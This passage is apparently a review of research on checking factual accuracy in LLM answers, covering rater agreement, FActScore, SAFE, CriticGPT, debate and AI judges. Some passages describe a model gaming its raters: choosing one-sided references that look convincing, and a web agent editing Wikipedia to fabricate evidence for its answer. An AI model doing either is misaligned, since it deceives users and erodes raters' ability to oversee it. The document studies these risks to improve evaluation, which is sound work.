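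The size of the gap is less certain. The students' score covers only claims that they had worded identically or almost identically, so it leaves out disagreements about what an answer was claiming. More than a quarter of the claims were opinions or admissions of ignorance, which may be easier to recognise than a subtle mismatch with a source. The score is also weak evidence about contradictions, because the students' final labels contained only eight, even though Lewis and colleagues deliberately included 20 conversations in which an AI model had detected one.

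Rashkin and colleagues' raters agreed less with experts than with each other. The experts were two of the authors, who had discussed 50 examples from each of two datasets until they agreed. For chatbot answers, alpha was 0.76 among the raters and 0.54 between raters and experts. For news summaries, it was 0.69 and 0.61. The raters tended to be more lenient than the experts. Most disagreements about whether the document supported a chatbot answer arose when the answer and the document named someone differently, for example by full name in one and surname in the other.

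Lewis and colleagues found similar leniency in older datasets. Their students' verdicts differed from the original labels on 60 of 227 answers. In 52 of these, the original raters had accepted an answer in which the students found a problem. The students marked at least one claim as unsupported or contradicted in 34 of the 52, and found subjective or uncertain content in the other 18. Checking claims separately may have made the students more careful, but their instructions also differed from those given to the original raters.

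### Supported answers that don't help

A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. Suppose a user uploads a company's annual report and asks why revenue fell in the third quarter. The report fully supports the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", but the reply is useless because it doesn't identify the challenges.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. AI judges check whether the document supports every claim in the answer that needs support, and a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer fail. They also check whether the answer deals with the request. In the original version, an answer failed this second check only if all three judges rejected it. Failing these answers lowered models' scores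 by 1 to 5 points. The top score was 83.6%, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The judges often accepted unsupported answers. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on about 400 answers that people had already labelled:

| Judge | Unsupported answers it accepted | Supported answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |

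These figures are for the instructions that worked best with each judge. GPT-4o accepted 94% of unsupported answers when it was asked only for a verdict on the whole response. It did much better when asked to label every sentence and copy out the supporting passage.

Mistakes like these make differences between models look smaller. If a judge accepts a share t of supported answers and a share f of unsupported ones, the difference between two models' scores is the real difference in their rates of support multiplied by t − f. For these three judges, t − f averages 0.44, so a real difference of 10 points would appear as about 4, assuming the judges make mistakes at the same rate on every model's answers.

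In December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced an updated version of the test as part of a larger set. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They tested the new judges on 320 answers, 68 of them unsupported. The published percentages imply that Gemini accepted 35 of the 68 unsupported answers (51%) and GPT-5 accepted 22 (32%). Overall, Gemini was right on 76% of the answers and GPT-5 on 72%, but a judge that accepted everything would have been right on 79%. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose the judges by a measure that weights performance on supported and unsupported answers equally.

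Here are some of the scores they published, with each model's score on a separate test of recalling facts without any sources:

| Model | Answers that passed the document test | Facts recalled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

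These models are now at least a year old. The top score is lower than in the original version, but the judges changed, so this doesn't show that models got worse. OpenAI's o3 recalled nearly twice as many facts as Claude 4.5 Opus but was much worse at answering from a document. An answer can fail the document test if the model adds a true fact from memory, so a model's recall score is a poor guide to its document score.

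### Labels for medical citations

A medical answer may cite several papers for one claim, and they may not all agree. The 2024 BioGen task at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, had models answer clinical questions and cite abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. TREC's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs* tell raters to pick out each claim and give every abstract cited for it one of four labels:

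- **Supports:** at least one sentence agrees with the claim.
- **Contradicts:** at least one sentence disagrees with the claim or states the opposite.
- **Neutral:** the abstract is on the right topic but neither confirms nor refutes the claim.
- **Not relevant:** the abstract has nothing to do with the claim.

The last two labels help a developer find the cause of a bad citation. "Not relevant" suggests the model found or cited the wrong paper, while "neutral" suggests it found a reasonable paper but claimed more than the abstract supports. Raters also select the sentences they relied on, so another person can check the verdict quickly.

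An abstract with one sentence for the claim and another against it fits the definitions of both "supports" and "contradicts", and the guidelines don't cover this case. Abstracts also leave out most of a paper, so a claim that the full text supports could get the label "neutral".

Raters separately label each claim as required, unnecessary, borderline or inappropriate, where "inappropriate" includes claims that may harm the patient. A rater can therefore record that a citation supports a claim but that the claim doesn't belong in the answer.

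### Convincing but one-sided references

WebGPT's raters checked answers against passages that the model had selected. Nakano and colleagues warned that this rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement improves sleep. A model could cite the one small trial that found a benefit and leave out five larger ones that didn't. The cited trial might support every claim in the answer, so the rater would have no reason to object.

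Nakano and colleagues saw signs that WebGPT tends to accept the assumptions in a question. They wrote sceptical, neutral and believing questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. Believing questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, but the test was too small to be sure.

They suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, in a form of debate. According to *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), TREC's 2025 BioGen track later required systems to find citations that explicitly refute existing claims. In the supplement example, the rater would then see at least some of the larger trials. This helps only if the system finds the opposing evidence, and the rater must still decide which side is stronger, which is harder than judging whether one passage supports one claim.

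Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms could also create reliable-looking evidence for its answer by editing Wikipedia, and that training might reinforce this if it happened by chance. Their model, WebGPT, could only run searches and follow existing links, but many current AI agents can fill in forms.

### Unreliable and outdated pages

A passage from a bad website can fully support a false claim. When asked whether a dream and a wish will make you succeed, WebGPT used an unreliable source to answer that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". It did so even though Bing filtered the search results and contractors had instructions to prefer trustworthy references. Nakano and colleagues think WebGPT made this mistake because the question came from a test designed to trigger misconceptions, while the model had trained mostly on ordinary questions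 from Reddit.

The obvious way to deal with unreliable sources is to give raters rules about source quality, which WebGPT's raters had to apply before they judged whether a source supported a claim. But whoever writes the rules has to decide which sources to trust. Nakano and colleagues found these decisions difficult and didn't expect everyone to agree with them. Lewis and colleagues avoided the problem by asking only whether an answer was faithful to the text the system had received. This probably helped their students agree, but their labels can't show when an answer repeats a false claim from a bad source.

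Reliable pages can also go out of date. A 2015 article that names the US president supports a claim that is now wrong. The contractors who compared WebGPT's answers with Reddit's were told to accept an answer if it had been accurate at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden all counted as the current president. The rule was fair to old Reddit answers but would be a bad one for a chatbot in use today. Cheng and colleagues instead kept questions that named a date or whose answers were unlikely to change. That makes a benchmark easier to maintain, but it leaves out the questions where an outdated source does the most harm. For those, raters would need to record both the page's date and its reliability.

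### Claims that combine several passages

Some claims need several facts to support them. Rashkin and colleagues use the example of a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes in total. A document that lists the three films at 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports this, but only if the rater adds the numbers, knows that these films make up the trilogy and assumes that all three times are for the cinema versions. Raters with different background knowledge may therefore disagree about whether the document supports the claim.

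The problem is worse when the facts are in different documents. If one page gave George Harrison's birthday and another gave the album's release date, neither page alone would support the claim that he was 25. Rashkin and colleagues' definition allows for this, because P can be a set of passages. The 2024 BioGen labels apply to one abstract at a time, so a claim that needs two abstracts could be labeled "neutral" for both. A developer could add a label for the cited documents as a group and have raters write down the steps that connect them.

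Supported claims can also be misleading when combined. For example, a summary might report two events correctly but put them in the wrong order. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had raters judge each summary as a whole, even though this doesn't show which part is wrong. Splitting an answer into single claims makes the wrong part easier to find, but can hide errors in how the claims fit together. Lewis and colleagues say their datasets contain relatively short source documents and may not reflect the difficulty of checking evidence from several documents.

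### Evidence buried in a long text

To label a claim "not mentioned", a rater has to be confident that nothing in the document supports or contradicts it, which may mean reading the whole document. The average document in FACTS Grounding is about 2,500 tokens long and takes seven or eight minutes to read, while the longest would take well over an hour. By the end of the project, Rashkin and colleagues' raters spent an average of 73 seconds on a chatbot answer and 264 seconds on a news summary, which they had to check against a whole article.

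Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) built GENAUDIT, a tool that highlights the sentences in a document that bear on each claim in an answer and suggests corrections to the answer. They gave people three minutes to find the errors in a summary of a news article, and each person checked some summaries with the tool and some without it. People found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it.

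Without help, the raters missed more than a third of the wrong words, even though they were the best four of 23 applicants and had the article in front of them. This suggests that people can miss many errors when checking against a reference document. These raters had little time, though, and GPT-3.5 had inserted the errors, so the figure may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from highlighting evidence and how much from the suggested corrections. That matters because the tool was much better at finding evidence than at finding wrong words. In a separate test on summaries with natural errors, it found 91% of the relevant evidence but only 40% of the wrong words. It found 55% of the wrong words in summaries of news articles, the kind of text in the experiment, and 23% in summaries of Reddit posts. If people stop looking once they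 have dealt with the suggestions, a tool like this could make them miss errors they would otherwise have found. Krishna and colleagues reported only the overall share of errors people found, so their results don't show whether this happened.

### Citations that nobody opens

Nakano and colleagues also worried that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative and could lead people to rely on them too much. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports this concern, because links that most people never opened made some wrong answers seem better justified.

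A developer can make raters look at the source by requiring them to select the sentence that supports each claim, as TREC does. Users don't have to do this. Nakano and colleagues suggested documenting the system's limitations, but a user can't tell from a general warning which citation is bad.

### Searching beyond the cited page

Raters who can check other sources may catch a reference that is selective, unreliable or outdated. For the test of recalled facts, Cheng and colleagues gave raters a question, a proposed answer and a web page that might confirm it, but told them to judge the answer by what they could find anywhere on the web. An answer counted as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if the raters found no support for it, or if sources disagreed. Three raters checked each answer and also had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed it.

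This comes much closer to measuring truth, but each of these questions asked for a single short fact with one clear answer. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, many less clear-cut. Even the specialists in DeepFact, who could search as widely as they liked, missed many errors without help from AI. Developers could save the wider search for claims that would do harm if false, and check the rest only against their citations. None of these teams tested how many errors this approach would miss.

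## Scoring claim by claim and checking with AI help

A long answer can mix dozens of true claims with a few false ones, and a single verdict on the whole answer can't show how many are false. Researchers therefore split answers into claims and score each one. This is slow for people, so researchers have built AI checkers to do it. They have also tested whether AI can help human raters find errors they would otherwise miss.

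### From an answer to a list of claims

Most of these checkers start by having a language model split the answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information. The model then rewrites each statement so that it makes sense by itself. The invented reply about penicillin, which gave the wrong year for Fleming's Nobel Prize, might become this list:

1. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin.
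2. Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928.
3. Fleming discovered penicillin at St Mary's Hospital in London.
4. A mould contaminated one of Fleming's culture plates.
5. The mould on Fleming's plate killed the bacteria around it.
6. Fleming shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain.
7. Fleming received the Nobel Prize in 1943.

The original sentence about the prize began with "He", so the model replaces it with the person's name. The checker then searches a source, such as Wikipedia or the whole web, and labels each claim as supported or not supported.

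Six of the seven claims are right, for a score of 86%. If the model had combined claims 6 and 7 into one, the score would have been five out of six (83%). If it had split claim 6 into three, the score would have been eight out of nine (89%). Scores are therefore comparable only when the answers were split into claims by the same method.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave this share a formal definition. For an answer y and a source C,

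f(y) = (claims in y that C supports) / (all claims in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested the score on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because this combination fits the assumptions fairly well.

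Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT split the biographies into claims, which human annotators could revise. A second group of freelancers then looked up each claim in Wikipedia. A biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the system, and cost about $4 to check. When two people checked the same biography, they gave the same label 88% to 96% of the time.

The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity's search-based system. Those systems are long out of date, but their errors are still informative. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also made more errors later in a biography, so a rater who reads the opening carefully and skims the rest will miss a disproportionate share of them.

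A model can get a high FActScore by writing little. ChatGPT declined to answer 14.2% of the prompts, and these didn't count toward its score. One biography of Mary I of England scored well even though it described her exclusion from the line of succession without explaining how she became queen. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the score together with how often the model declined and how many claims it made.

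They also tried replacing the freelancers with AI. For each of the three systems, at least one automatic method came within two percentage points of the human score. The labels on single claims were less reliable. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller model combined with a statistical check, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, which made its overall scores too high. The other method's mistakes went in both directions and cancelled out. Accurate overall scores may be good enough for comparing models, but they don't help a rater who needs to know which claim is wrong.

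### What F1@K rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, added a measure of how much an answer covers. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, then

P = S / (S + N)

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of claims with support. R is recall, which here means how close the answer comes to K supported claims, a target that the testers choose. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. With K at 64, a short and a long answer might compare like this:

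| | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Long answer | 60 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The long answer scores twice as high even though it contains 15 unsupported claims and the short one only two.

This strongly rewards guessing. Until an answer reaches K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The short answer would gain from any extra claim with more than about a 21% chance of being supported. Kalai and colleagues found the same kind of incentive in tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Once the answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise, and a new claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the share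 of existing claims that are supported.

The choice of K can decide which answer scores higher. With K at 20, the short answer scores 0.90 and the long one 0.89. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) used a related measure called VeriScore, in which K is the median number of claims per answer in each set of prompts. Their values ranged from 31 to 55. A K chosen this way reflects how much models usually write, which may be far more than a question like "Who discovered penicillin?" needs.

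### How SAFE compared with human raters

Wei and colleagues also built an automatic checker called SAFE, which runs up to five Google searches for each claim and has a language model decide whether the results support the claim. They tested SAFE on 16,011 claims that Min and colleagues' freelancers had labelled. It gave the same label as the freelancers 72% of the time.

Wei and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 of the disagreements themselves, using anything they could find on the web. They decided that SAFE was right in 76 cases, the freelancers in 19 and neither in five. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the freelancers.

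If SAFE and the freelancers were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would have labelled about 93% of the claims correctly and the freelancers about 77%. These are upper limits, because nobody rechecked the claims on which they agreed. The freelancers had to judge whether Wikipedia supported a claim, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could use the whole web. A freelancer who followed the instructions and labelled a true claim unsupported because it wasn't in Wikipedia was therefore counted as wrong. The researchers had also built SAFE. The result is good evidence that an AI checker can compete with ordinary paid raters at a fraction of the price, but the 76 to 19 score probably exaggerates its lead.

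SAFE reads only the short snippets on Google's results page, which can mislead it. In one example from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), repetitive snippets led SAFE to conclude that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. The paper also describes BAFE, a checker that runs one search per claim and works through the top five results. BAFE agreed with human labels more often than SAFE did.

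### Facts lost in splitting

A checker can also go wrong before it searches for evidence, when it extracts claims from an answer. In *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE's method had extracted from answers to real users' questions. About 12.7% were incomplete, and half of these left out a condition. For example, one answer predicted that the gold price would fall if people stopped wanting gold jewellery. The extracted claim was "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more", so a checker would have judged a prediction that the answer never made. Most of the other incomplete claims didn't make clear who or what they were about.

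The method also dropped an average of 1.24 links per answer, such as a statement that one event caused another or came before it. Sometimes the link is the only false part. If an answer says that Fleming went on holiday because he had discovered penicillin, both claims are true and only the "because" is false. A checker that keeps only the two claims would give the sentence a perfect score.

VeriFact, the team's own checker, adds a repair step. Three language models look for incomplete claims and missing links, and a model then rewrites the claims or adds new ones. Each model alone agreed poorly with the annotators (0.33 after correcting for chance). But when the team counted every problem flagged by at least one model, the three together caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing links. False alarms do little harm at this stage, because a good claim usually stays correct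 after rewriting. The repairs reduced missing links by 37%, so most remained. VeriFact produced 19.2% fewer incomplete claims than the best alternative.

Liu and colleagues also wanted to replace the fixed K with a target that fits each question. For each of 1,096 questions, they listed facts that a good answer might include, and measured recall as the share of the list that an answer covers. For 447 questions, the facts came from popular Reddit answers. For the rest, they came from the answers of four language models, after checking. On these questions, an answer gets no credit for an important fact that all four models left out.

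### Checkers in 2026

Newer checkers are designed to do the same work with fewer searches and less computing. *EAVer* (2026) describes a model that splits an answer into claims, rates its confidence in each one, and groups claims about the same person or thing so that one search covers several. It searches only if at least one claim in the group has medium or low confidence. This avoids many searches, but a false claim that the model rates as certain may never be checked by a search.

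*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for factual errors in peer reviewers' comments on scientific papers. For example, one reviewer complained that a paper tested only a model called Gopher, but the paper's appendix had results from another model. A language model rewrites each comment as one to six explicit statements without seeing the paper. A much cheaper model then reads the paper and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The comment gets the score of its lowest-scoring statement, so one false statement is enough to give the whole comment a low score, whereas under FActScore it would only lower the average.

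The table gives each method's AUC for telling correct comments from incorrect ones, multiplied by 100, so chance is 50.

| Method | Language-processing papers | Machine-learning papers | Natural-science papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 reads the paper and the whole comment | 63.2 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Cheap model reads the paper and the whole comment | 49.9 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| PremiseCheck | 63.0 | 68.7 | 67.5 |

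Splitting the comments let the cheap model match GPT-5.5 at about half the cost, but neither method performed well. Reviewers made these errors after reading the paper, the evidence against the errors can be anywhere in a long text, and under 5% of the language-processing comments contain such an error.

In NewsBench, experts often disagreed about whether news claims were true. Its AI judge did moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.69 averaged over true and false claims. These projects test different kinds of claims, so their figures don't show which checker is best.

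### When an AI explanation is convincingly wrong

A checker that makes this many mistakes might still be useful to a human rater. Si, Goyal and colleagues tested this with 80 crowdworkers in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection people had written to fool others. Some saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation from ChatGPT with its verdict, or both.

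A fifth group saw two explanations, one supporting the claim and one opposing it. Si and colleagues hoped this would stop people from uncritically accepting ChatGPT's conclusions.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT's usual explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
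| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, compared with 59% without help. The explanations were much quicker to read. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. Some said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages.

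Showing both sides reduced this problem. Accuracy rose by 21 points where ChatGPT had been wrong, but it fell by 14 points where ChatGPT had been right, which was the case for most claims. A model can often produce a good argument for a false answer. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He ranks fifth, but ChatGPT's supporting explanation repeated the error. Sometimes the argument for the wrong side was visibly flawed. When asked to refute the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, ChatGPT wrote that Neptune has 14 and called this a contradiction.

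Each group had only 16 people, and ChatGPT's explanations were right 78% of the time. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, they would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. A more accurate model would therefore make explanations more helpful on average. But people would still accept about two thirds of the wrong explanations, which are the cases where a developer most needs a human rater.

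### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues found a way to use AI that avoids some of this. Their AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of sentences from Gemini's answers, while a majority vote of raters got 80.6% right. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were more accurate than the AI, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

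The team then tested different kinds of help for raters on the 280 sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. These raters couldn't see the AI's verdict. They did better than unaided raters when the verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy with a majority vote of raters who saw only the evidence.

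When the team repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and its confidence, now made them less accurate overall. A developer who introduces this kind of help would therefore need to keep checking whether raters are more accurate with it than without it.

### Marking or removing doubtful claims

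Users could also benefit from a claim-by-claim check if the chatbot showed them the results. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested ways of doing this on 148 employees of their company, IBM. The participants read biographies by ChatGPT in which 43% of the claims were wrong, then judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page. Some participants saw the false parts highlighted in orange or the true parts highlighted in blue. Others saw the false parts replaced with "[..]" or with vaguer wording. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became moving to another country in the 1950s.

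| Version of the answer | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False parts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

Surprisingly, people were least accurate when the false parts were highlighted. They may have relied on the colours instead of opening Wikipedia, or misunderstood what orange meant. They were significantly less accurate than people who saw answers with the false parts removed or made vague, but the difference from those who saw the unchanged answer could be due to chance.

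Removing false claims makes an answer more accurate, so people had good reason to trust it more. But Do and Geyer used human labels and edited the vague versions by hand. A real checker would remove some true claims and leave some false ones, and readers might then trust the remaining errors more than before. The method also suits users better than raters, because raters can't count errors they never see.

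### Critique models

A critique model reads a question and an answer and writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment, which tested OpenAI's CriticGPT on computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the team used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique correctly described it or merely sounded thorough.

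CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

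CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques tended to include more real bugs and more false ones. When contractors edited its comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted comments but less often added their own, so people working this way are better at removing a critic's false alarms than at finding what it missed.

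CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, and most of that data wasn't code. Still, a reviewer can check a reported bug by running the program, but has to search for evidence to check a reported factual error. Jain and colleagues, who ran a more recent fact-checking experiment, note that people using CriticGPT didn't outperform CriticGPT alone. Their own system, which combined people and AI, did outperform their AI fact-checker, partly because it used people only where the AI was unsure.

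### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks one. The idea rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and made sure that about half the participants began with a false belief about their subject.

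For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might have to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported research. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. In a comparison group, where a single copy of Claude argued for one answer, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the final score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Based on the percentages, only 92 people judged a debate this way and 80 heard a single adviser, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

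When the team pooled judges' votes in groups and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Individual judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so a developer could accept their verdicts and send the other cases to someone else.

Results for AI judges were mixed. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

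Earlier studies also had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, debate has beaten a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage it hasn't consistently beaten judges who answered by themselves. Jain and colleagues tried a one-round version in which raters saw one argument for each verdict, and this didn't change their accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about Covid-19, the debaters could cite scientific articles but the judges couldn't open them. Professional fact-checkers usually can, and it isn't clear how much a debate would add to what they find on their own.

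### When an AI judge shares the errors

An AI judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it judges. Min and colleagues' biographies show how large the effect can be. They had ChatGPT label the claims twice, once from memory and once with passages from Wikipedia:

| System that wrote the biographies | Supported, according to people | According to ChatGPT from memory | According to ChatGPT with passages |
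|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| Perplexity | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT checked claims from memory, it accepted more of its own than of Perplexity's, although Perplexity's were more accurate. InstructGPT and ChatGPT both came from OpenAI and wrote from memory, so they were probably prone to the same errors. Giving ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia removed most of the difference. *SAGE* (2025) reports a similar result for short answers. GPT-3.5 judged 81% of its own answers correct without search and 64% with it, close to the 63% found by comparing them with reference answers.

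Search doesn't help if the judge and the model rely on the same wrong page, or if the judge is so confident that it doesn't search. Common misconceptions are a particular risk, because two unrelated models may have learned them from similar text. Adding a human rater helps only with errors that the rater would notice. In DeepFact's audits, nobody corrected the claims that both the specialist and the AI agent got wrong.

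Some answers have to be worked out rather than looked up. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had people with finance degrees grade 1,200 model answers to questions about maths, reasoning and business, and compared those grades with AI judges' verdicts. The table covers only questions that the judge got wrong when it tried to answer them itself. Higher numbers mean closer agreement with the human graders, and 1 means perfect agreement.

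| Judge | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.21 on those it couldn't. An overall figure hides this gap if the judge can answer most of the questions. The problem gets worse when a weaker model judges a stronger one, because the stronger model will be right about more things that the judge gets wrong.

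A correct reference answer made more difference than a better judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed more closely with the human graders with good references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. But someone has to write those references, and the experts who worked on the new finance questions spent about an hour on each.

If developers have a model write the reference answers instead, some may be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used test, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. A judge relying on this reference would mark the correct answer wrong.
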